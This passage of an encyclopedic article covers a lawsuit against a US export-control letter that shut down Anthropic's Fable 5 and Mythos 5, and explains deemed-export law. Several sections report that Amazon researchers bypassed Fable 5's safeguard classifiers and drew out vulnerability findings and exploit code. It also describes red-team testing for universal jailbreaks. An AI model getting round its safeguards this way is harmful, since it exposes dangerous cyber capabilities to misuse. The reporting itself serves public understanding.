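# Legion LegalTech v. United States: the lawsuit over the order that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

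## The parties, the two models and how US export controls work

*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) was a lawsuit over a US government order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models of the AI developer Anthropic. The order, a Commerce Department letter of 12 June 2026, barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone. Legion, a California company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June, asking a judge to set the letter aside. Commerce lifted the restrictions within weeks and Legion dropped the case, apparently without a ruling on its claims. Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane discussed the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

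### Legion

Legion's founders met on Reddit, according to Santa Clara Law's *From Law School to Legion* (2024). Arthur Rothrock, a California lawyer who disliked the tedium of drafting, told Zihao Jiang his idea for having AI write legal documents. Two weeks later Jiang, who had studied law in Toronto, called to say he had built it for a Stanford hackathon on language models and law. The two were finalists there and decided to start a company, with Rothrock as chief executive and Jiang as chief operating officer.

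Legion, based in San Jose, sells its software to lawyers who handle lawsuits in California. A lawyer uploads case documents, such as emails, contracts and transcripts of testimony, and gets back a formatted draft to correct. The software first handled pleadings, the documents in which each side sets out its case, and discovery requests, which demand evidence from the other side. In March 2026 Legion (2026) announced a tool for motions (requests that a judge order something) and for trial briefs. The press release featured a customer, a six-lawyer San Francisco firm whose managing partner had used the software to produce 40 sets of discovery, about 950 requests, in two days. She estimated that the job would normally take an associate two weeks. Rothrock had earlier described the drafts as 80 to 90 percent finished, and the company left legal research to the attorneys because language models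 sometimes invent cases.

Legion's platform depends on Anthropic's models, and its software team includes Canadian nationals who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). An order against foreign nationals therefore affected an American company through its own staff. In its complaint, Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to building and operating its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). However, the platform was older than the model, since Legion had announced its motions tool three months before Fable 5 came out. Fable 5 was on the market for only a little over three days, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. On 12 June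 Legion lost its newest tool, but Anthropic's earlier models stayed available.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government. Anthropic had received the letter but was not a party to the suit.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June 2026. They shared the same underlying model but differed in their safeguards.

In April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a new tier above Opus, until then its most capable line. The company judged the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws too dangerous for general release, so it gave access only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was the first model of that tier open to the general public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class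 model to the public*. Developers could connect their own products to it from the first day, and ordinary subscribers could use it too. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to expand that group in consultation with the US government, and to open a similar programme for selected biology researchers.

Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect misuse, screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also screened for distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions to train a rival model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, handled it instead of Fable 5, and the user was told of the switch. Anthropic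 preferred this to refusing outright, partly because it had set the classifiers to be cautious and knew they would flag harmless requests. For the time being, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's early figures showed no such switch in more than 95 percent of sessions, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5. The classifiers were therefore the main barrier between the public and the model that Anthropic reserved for vetted defenders. Someone might get past them with a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards. Outsiders whom Anthropic paid to try found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that lets a user work with the model as if the safeguards were absent, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a brief first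 attempt, and Anthropic conceded that preventing them completely was probably impossible. A reported jailbreak set off the government's order three days later.

Customers never received a copy of either model, which matters for nearly all the law that follows. They sent a prompt over the internet and got an answer back. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the model weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. Weights are the billions of numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Some Anthropic employees did work with the weights directly.

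### Export controls from the beginning

An export control requires a company to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how to foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US controls on civilian products that also have military uses. Congress gave BIS its current powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS sets out the detailed rules in its Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it can impose requirements on an item's owner only if the item is "subject to the EAR."

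Such items can be commodities, software or technology. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), technology under ECRA includes information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item, whether it is on paper, on a disk or in somebody's head. A blueprint can be technology, and so can a spoken explanation of how to etch a chip.

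BIS controls these items in two ways. The first is a list that describes types of items by their technical features and gives each type an Export Control Classification Number. That number and the country of destination determine whether an exporter needs a license. The second is based on who will receive an item and what they will do with it. Part 744 of the EAR requires licenses for exports to certain end users or for certain end uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction or for the military intelligence services of countries including China and Russia. These rules can require a license even for a product that appears on no list.

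A license is the government's permission for one or more transactions. A license requirement is not quite a ban, because BIS may grant the license. But a company that goes ahead without one breaks the law, and while an application is pending, the effect on customers is the same as a ban.

The word "export" covers more than shipping. Suppose a company in California has designed a chip, and the design is technology on the control list. If the company emails the drawings to its office in Taiwan, that is an export. If it shows them in California to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, that is also an export, to India, even though the drawings stay in California. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The company needs a license to show the engineer the drawings if it would need one to send them to India. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers,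 lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways a deemed export can happen.

The controls still apply once the drawings are abroad. Forwarding them from the Taiwan office to Malaysia is a reexport. If the office shows them to a Malaysian colleague in Taipei, the Bureau of Industry and Security generally treats that as a deemed reexport to Malaysia. Passing them from one company in Taiwan to another is a "transfer (in-country)" under the EAR, which can need a license too.

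The deemed-export rule applies only to foreign persons. The term excludes US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders) and people with protected status, such as refugees. It includes almost everyone else, even a software developer who has lived in California for years on a temporary visa. Foreign governments and companies organised under foreign law also count, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirms in its public guidance, *Deemed exports*, that the rule stops applying once a person becomes a permanent resident or a naturalised citizen. For people the rule does cover, BIS looks only at their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The State Department, which controls weapons exports under separate rules, also counts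 earlier citizenships.

Legion was an American corporation and therefore not a foreign person, but its Canadian developers were foreign persons. They worked from Canada, so giving them a controlled item would be an ordinary export, and the government did not need the deemed-export rule to reach them. It needed that rule for foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. The rule applies to "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program. The Bureau of Industry and Security expressly excludes object code, the form that a computer runs. The central legal dispute about the order became whether anything is released to a person who types a question into Fable 5.

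### Letters to single companies

A company can ordinarily find out what needs a license by reading the regulations, but Part 744 also lets BIS impose a license requirement on a single company by notifying it directly. The notice is usually called an "is informed" letter, because the duty to get a license begins when BIS informs the exporter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes these letters as confidential and written. They appeal to the government because they are fast. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explained that a letter takes effect at once, without the notice-and-comment process in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and hears objections to it.

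The government had used such letters before, mainly to stop advanced chips from reaching China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce sent them "fairly regularly" to American exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment. A typical letter required a license for dealings with specific customers who might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. The government did not publish the letters, but they often preceded broader public restrictions.

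The order to Anthropic applied this familiar tool to a new kind of product. The chip letters concerned hardware, which a company ships to a buyer it can name. Anthropic had a service open to the public, and the requirement covered every foreign person in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The order also drew more public notice than the sweeping chip controls of October 2022, which arrived "with remarkably little media attention", as an analyst recalled in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), at a time when AI was still a subject for specialists.

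### The rule that would have listed model weights

BIS had once set out to control AI models by putting them on its list of controlled items. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule capped exports of advanced chips country by country. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule also extended export controls to the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers don't release the weights. It would have given model weights their own classification number.

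Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The department promised to publish a formal notice of repeal and to issue a replacement later.

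The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown wrote in June 2026 only that the administration had a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, BIS was not applying a list entry for model weights when Fable 5 came out, so the difference hardly mattered to Anthropic. Even the rule itself, as Mayer Brown noted, had covered weights and not models as such, and it would not have made clear how to treat a customer who only sends questions to a model and reads the replies.

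## The 12 June letter and why both models went dark for everyone

No list entry for AI models was in force, so the Commerce Department controlled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by writing to Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dated Friday 12 June. The department did not publish the text, but journalists soon had copies, and Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review.

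Lutnick's letter was not an executive order, which is a formal instruction signed by the President, although some headlines called it one, including the headline of TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The mix-up may have come from an executive order on AI that Trump had issued on 2 June. That order invited developers to voluntarily let the government test their most advanced models before release. It expressly avoided a licensing regime, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), whereas Lutnick's letter ten days later put one company under a license requirement.

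### What the letter required

Lutnick wrote, "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. BIS grants this type of license to a particular applicant for the transactions set out in the application. Anthropic needed one before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, and the letter expressly included deemed exports and deemed reexports.

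Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026) matches these terms to the definitions in the EAR. They cover sending the model across a border, passing it on within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The letter named the models as the controlled items, without singling out their weights or particular kinds of answer.

The requirement applied to transactions "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", so either the destination or the recipient's status was enough to trigger it. The destination test applied to Britain and Canada just as it did to China. Read literally, it even covered an American citizen who opened Fable 5 in a Paris hotel, if using the model there counts as exporting it to France. The status test covered a programmer in San Francisco on a work visa. Anthropic and most of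 the press wrote of "foreign nationals", which is slightly too broad because the EAR's term excludes green card holders.

The letter did not exempt Anthropic's own staff. Many of the company's foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Those who were citizens or permanent residents could keep using them, but those on temporary visas could not. Rozenshtein noted that a control on the weights alone might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5.

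Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the ECRA power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

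To get a license, Anthropic had to apply through SNAP-R, the BIS online portal, and mention the letter in the field for additional information. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review such applications, but they had no formal role in reviewing the letter itself, so Commerce could impose the license requirement alone. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

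Failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The requirement had no end date and would stand until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. On 18 June, four members of the US House of Representatives (2026) asked Lutnick what criteria he would apply before revising or rescinding it. On 30 June, he wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

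### From a phone call to the shutdown

The letter followed a day and a half of phone calls that began with Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon researchers testing the newly released Fable 5 had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government learned of the finding on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials that had been scheduled for an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because AI-driven attacks might threaten the financial system. Jassy told Bessent about Fable 5 the same day, but said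 he was also concerned about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios heard that at least five other companies also phoned senior officials that evening and the next morning.

An administration official told Axios that officials had spoken with Anthropic for hours early on Friday, trying without success to get it to pull the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that there was no sign before the warning that the government saw the export of Fable as a threat to national security. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the second source counted the morning's calls as part of the warning.

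An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". The caller gave no further details. Amodei and other Anthropic officials argued to the administration that the bypass was relatively simple, that other models could produce the same results, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

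The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

Later accounts often place the 90-minute deadline in the letter. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) does, and according to TechRadar, so did Legion's complaint. The early reporting by Axios and Fortune is more convincing, because it puts the deadline before the letter and, in Axios's case, gives the hour of the call. Anthropic also wrote afterwards that the order "took effect immediately", which leaves no room for a grace period. Most likely, the government made two demands that day. It told Anthropic by phone to withdraw both models altogether, and by letter to stop unlicensed foreign access.

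### How a ban on foreigners shut out Americans

Under the written demand, Americans in the United States could still lawfully use both models after 5:21 pm, and Anthropic needed no license to serve them. They lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from the people it had to block.

To keep serving permitted users, Anthropic would have had to know each user's location and citizenship or immigration status. It could restrict access by location to some extent, and Axios noted that it was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries. Status was harder to determine. An American student and her roommate from India, who is on a visa, may use the same internet connection and the same kind of account, and nothing in their prompts shows which of them is a foreign person. To find out, Anthropic would have had to ask users for a passport or green card and check it,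 for a product it described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

Anthropic would also have had to rely on business customers such as Legion, which has developers in Canada, to sort their own users. When a company builds Fable 5 into its own software, Anthropic deals with the company and may know nothing about the staff and clients whose questions reach the model.

Anthropic might have built such checks with enough warning, but the requirement applied at once. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Applying for a license would not have helped that evening, since the requirement applied until BIS granted one. Until then, on Commerce's view of the law, every use by a foreign person was a possible violation. An imperfect filter would have been little protection, because even one that stopped 99.9%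 of foreign users would let a thousand through if a million tried. Anthropic could either turn Fable 5 off or keep it running and risk prosecution.

This explanation fits Fable 5 better than Mythos 5. Only a small group of vetted organisations, all known to Anthropic by name, had access to Mythos 5. But those organisations employ foreign nationals, and Anthropic would have had to get each one to separate its foreign nationals from its other staff before anyone could log in again. According to Mayer Brown, when Commerce let some partners back in on 26 June, it had to exempt their foreign employees too.

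Lutnick apparently foresaw that a ban on foreigners would remove the models for everyone. A reporter's post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, recounts an exchange from that Friday in which Amodei told him, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The post is a second-hand account of a private conversation, but it agrees with the rest of the evidence. The government had asked for a complete withdrawal before it sent the letter, and an administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems had been hardened, perhaps within a few weeks. Export controls target foreign countries and foreign persons, so a ban on foreign access was the closest they came to a recall. The ban worked as a recall because Anthropic could not check nationality.

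### The disputed reason

Reuters and Bloomberg both had copies of the letter but reported its reasoning differently. Reuters wrote that Lutnick had acted because officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions and only cited laws that deal with that kind of risk. The two accounts are largely compatible, because Lutnick named the risk in the terms of section 744.22 but gave no facts to support it. Harvard Law Review observed that he never explained which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible, and Anthropic complained that the letter lacked "specific details" of the concern.

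The public learned about the bypass from Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials had told the company the bypass prompted the decision, and Anthropic disclosed it the same night. A later letter from members of the US Senate (2026) said the national security concern was "undisclosed" at the time and "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding".

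David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, gave the government's fullest account over the following weekend. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, but Anthropic refused and "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". An unnamed official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause access.

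Anthropic replied that there was very little to fix. It had so far received only verbal evidence from the government. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. The company added that probably no developer could build perfect safeguards, so a rule requiring a recall over one narrow jailbreak would stop almost every new release in the industry. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before launch and had approved its release.

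Anthropic's later tests support much of this. On 30 June it named three less capable models that could identify the same vulnerabilities: its own Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. All eight models it listed, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in the results, and its 12 June statement had not mentioned the exploit code. But Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security and an outside expert, came to a similar view after Anthropic shared the Amazon report with her. She told Axios that the government's reaction looked "way out of line" with the researchers' findings. That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

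None of this fully answers the government's concern. Anthropic looked at what the bypass had produced and found nothing that weaker models could not do, while officials were thinking about the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. If so, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, because bypassing Fable 5's safeguards might give access to a model that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus made the point more bluntly to Anthropic's critics and defenders alike, saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually.

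The central question is how much a narrow bypass indicates about the chance of a broad one. Anthropic designed Fable 5 expecting small failures. Its cautious classifiers also blocked many harmless requests, so a minor jailbreak would usually unlock only some of those, and the company put the Amazon finding in this category. The government has published no evidence that anyone used the bypass to reach abilities specific to Mythos. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about the finding itself, but that does not settle how much risk a government should accept from a model of this kind when its safeguards have been on the market for three days.

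Anthropic has never said publicly that it turned down a request for a fix, but its arguments to officials that Friday suggest that it saw no need for one. It later made one by training a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government had given Anthropic 90 minutes, but the work was part of more than two weeks of talks and testing.

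Asked about Jassy's call at a House committee hearing in July, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. According to Anthropic, researchers from the centre tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce has not published the evaluation Kessler mentioned, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reached a different conclusion before the letter went out.

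Other reported motives predate the Amazon finding. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relay. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that they suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Anthropic was also fighting in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some observers saw the letter as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, wrote that he could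 not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The Post's report would help explain how the government went from Jassy's call to a worldwide license requirement in about a day.

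## What Legion claimed and what it asked the court to do

Legion argued mainly that Commerce had no legal power to issue the letter, whatever the risk from a jailbreak, so its lawsuit did not depend on who was right about the Amazon finding. The company opened the case by filing a complaint in the federal district court in Washington, DC, on Tuesday 23 June, eleven days after the letter. The details below are second-hand, from journalists and lawyers who described the complaint and quoted parts of it.

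### The parties

Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that the defendants included Lutnick, who had signed the letter. Plaintiffs trying to stop a federal order usually name the responsible official, because a court directs an injunction at the people who would enforce it. Diana Shutzer, Nick Solosky and Greg Ewing of Spencer Fane represented Legion. Shutzer's practice covers export controls and government contracts.

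Anthropic was neither a plaintiff nor a defendant. Legion blamed the government for the shutdown, though a customer that loses a contracted service would ordinarily seek a remedy from its supplier. Legion did claim a contractual right to Fable 5, but apparently to show that the letter had taken away something it was entitled to. The press coverage does not make clear whether Anthropic had promised Legion any particular model for any length of time.

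Bloomberg and The Next Web both describe Legion as an American company with some Canadian developers who work from Canada, which fits everything else known about it. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) wrongly calls it a Canadian startup. That difference would change the case, because a company organised under Canadian law would itself be a foreign person, and on Commerce's reading Anthropic would have needed a license to serve it at all.

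SamSearch, a company that sells software to government contractors, puts the development team in Colorado, perhaps a mistake for "Canada". The letter would not have barred an American developer in Colorado from using Fable 5. SamSearch also dates the lawsuit to 7 August, which cannot be right because Gizmodo published an article about it on the evening of 23 June, and Harvard Law Review dates the complaint to that day.

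### The harm Legion described

Legion's Canadian developers were its clearest link between the letter and the harm, because the letter itself barred them from using Fable 5. The company's American employees lost access only because Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone. If Anthropic had found a way to restore access for Americans, the Canadian developers would still have had none.

One report, Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government for cutting off*, says that part of Legion's team still had no access after Anthropic restored Fable 5 with nationality-based controls. If so, Legion's American staff would have been using the model again, and the company's claim of harm would have been much weaker.

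The evidence is against it. The Next Web reported on 24 June that both models were still offline. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce's 26 June letter easing the restrictions exempted certain users of Mythos 5 but kept the license requirement for Fable 5. Anthropic also had no reliable way to check nationality. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after Commerce had dropped the license requirement and Anthropic no longer had a reason to check.

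Legion said in its complaint, as quoted by Bloomberg, that it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously". It alleged that each further day without the tool disrupted its product and operations, kept its engineers from their work and reduced its chances of survival. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff has to show that it is likely to suffer "irreparable" harm, meaning harm that a court cannot put right later, for example by awarding money. To show this, Legion described the pace of frontier AI in its complaint as "blistering" and said that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact". On this view, a ruling in a year's time would be worth little even if Legion won, because its rivals would have spent the year building better products.

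This argument has some merit. A small company that builds on other firms' models competes partly by adopting each new one quickly, and Legion could not recover lost months if it got Fable 5 back after a newer model had replaced it. However, the shutdown was worldwide, so any rival that used Anthropic's models lost Fable 5 on the same evening. Legion could fall behind only competitors that used other developers' models or made better use of the older ones. Legion could use either kind of model too, unless its contracts or software prevented it.

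Legion's description of the harm as "existential" is harder to accept. Legion had been selling its software before Fable 5 existed, and Anthropic's earlier models remained available. The company may have reorganised its development around Fable 5 in the three days it had access, but a business that could not survive losing such a new tool would already have been in trouble. The claim is more plausible as a forecast of the effects of a long ban. The letter had no end date, and if Commerce had restricted each new model in the same way, Legion's Canadian developers would have fallen further behind with every release.

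The complaint was probably wrong to say that the letter contained the 90-minute deadline, but the mistake would have done little damage to Legion's main claims. Whether Commerce had the power to control the models did not depend on how long it gave Anthropic to obey.

### The legal claims

Legion alleged that the government's action went beyond ECRA and IEEPA and was unlawful under the APA, according to MLex.

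Legion's claim under ECRA was its most direct challenge to the letter, because BIS draws its powers from that statute. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion argued that a customer who uses a model over the internet does not receive a "release" of the model. The company relied on ECRA and on section 734.13 of the EAR, which defines an export and contains the deemed-export rule. Because its own developers were in Canada, Legion also needed to show that sending them the model's answers did not export the model across the border.

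Legion could have won this point without persuading a judge that AI models are beyond export control. If the court had agreed that answering a prompt exports nothing, Commerce could still have required a license before Anthropic sent the model weights abroad or showed them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. But Anthropic could have turned Fable 5 back on for its customers, who never received the weights.

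BIS also had no control-list entry in force for models that customers use over the internet. An "is informed" letter does not require one, but without one Commerce had no general rule to rely on if the letter failed.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency, is a less obvious target because Lutnick had not cited it. Legion may have addressed it in case the government invoked it as a second source of authority. The Treasury Department already uses IEEPA to restrict some cloud services to Russia, as Harvard Law Review points out, so it would have been a natural statute for the government's lawyers to consider.

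IEEPA's Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3), bars the President from using the emergency power to regulate "informational materials" such as publications, films and artworks. Legion also argued, in paragraphs 80 to 84 of the complaint, that the letter restricted material of this kind. A customer in Toronto who reads Fable 5's written answer to a question is doing something much like reading a publication. But the exemption limits a power that Commerce had not said it was using.

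The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets out how federal agencies must act, and it lets courts set aside decisions that exceed an agency's statutory authority, skip a required procedure or lack a rational explanation. MLex's summary describes the government as "exceeding" the APA, which must mean violating it, since the APA gives no agency any power over exports. Mayer Brown confirms that one of Legion's grounds was that the government had exceeded its statutory authority. The lack of a rational explanation would have been another obvious ground, because Lutnick had given no facts to support the risk he named. But ECRA exempts most export-control decisions from review under the APA, so Legion might have had to find another way to get its case heard.

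Neither MLex's summary nor Bloomberg's report mentions a constitutional claim. Legion's argument about informational materials did raise some First Amendment concerns, since Harvard Law Review traces the exemption for such materials to the free access to information that the amendment protects. If Legion left the Constitution out, that would have been sensible, because courts generally prefer to decide a case on a statute when they can. A judge could have ruled for Legion by reading "export" narrowly, without deciding whether a language model's answers count as speech.

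### What the court could have given Legion

Legion asked the court to vacate (cancel) the letter and to bar the government from enforcing it. Without the license requirement, Anthropic could have reopened both models to anyone it chose, including the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute was evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web. An order that protected only Legion would have been much less useful, because Anthropic would have had to run Fable 5 for a single customer.

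Reports differ on whether Legion had already asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the letter while the case went on. MLex wrote that Legion was seeking one, and The Next Web wrote that Legion said it would. Mealey's wrote that Legion had asked the court to restore its access in the meantime. The Next Web's version is probably the most accurate, because the Washington court requires a plaintiff to request a preliminary injunction in a separate document from the complaint, so Legion could announce the request on 23 June but needed a further filing to make it.

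Legion needed that second filing because the government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, which would have taken the case to late August before either side argued the merits. Without a quick order to suspend the letter, Legion would have had to endure for months the harm that it said might destroy the company.

Even if Legion had won completely, the judge could have removed the legal obstacle but could not have ordered Anthropic to switch Fable 5 back on, because Anthropic was not a defendant. There was little risk that Anthropic would keep the model off, since it had called the government's action disproportionate and was trying to get the restrictions lifted.

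### What Rothrock and Anthropic said

Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, presented the case as a warning to the whole industry. According to SamSearch, he asked what would stop the government from doing the same to any other AI provider, at any time and with as little notice. The SamSearch page has mistakes elsewhere, so his exact wording is uncertain.

His point matters for a company like Legion because companies normally protect themselves against an unreliable supplier by having a second one. Legion could have moved its software to an OpenAI model, but if Commerce could withdraw that model by letter too, the move would have cost money without reducing the risk.

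Mayer Brown's lawyers, who did not represent Legion, reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that if BIS extended the letter's reasoning, any company offering AI-driven cloud products could face the same treatment, especially one selling security tools that find software flaws. Three days after Legion sued, a second AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. The request was not a license requirement, and the developer called it a short-term step, but it shows that the government's interest in controlling releases went beyond Anthropic. However, an administration official had told Axios that no other model yet surpassed the bar set by Mythos, so in June the danger to other providers mostly concerned their future models.

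Anthropic did not publicly take Legion's side. A spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter as quickly as possible, and that it remained committed to working with the government to protect critical infrastructure and keep the US ahead in AI. The Next Web reported that the thanks came from an earlier statement, which Anthropic pointed to when asked about the suit. The White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately comment.

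Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon in Washington and California over the "supply chain risk" label, so it was not generally reluctant to sue. It probably held back here because of the state of its talks with Commerce, which could end the restrictions at any time with another letter. A lawsuit might have taken months and damaged those talks. As far as is publicly known, Legion had no part in them.

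## Whether using a model over the internet is an export

Legion's main claim was that Anthropic exports nothing when it answers a customer's prompt. Bloomberg quoted Lutnick as requiring a license for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the two models. That requirement could shut out Legion's developers only if using Fable 5 from Canada counted as one of these. Commerce said it did, a position Mayer Brown called novel.

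### How the regulations define an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines two relevant kinds of export. An ordinary export is an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" of an item, "in any manner". A deemed export takes place inside the country when a company releases or transfers "'technology' or source code (but not object code)" to a foreign person.

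The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "release" separately, in section 734.15, using wording it adopted in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). A foreign person's "visual or other inspection" of an item is a release if it "reveals 'technology' or source code subject to the EAR". So are "oral or written exchanges with a foreign person of 'technology' or source code".

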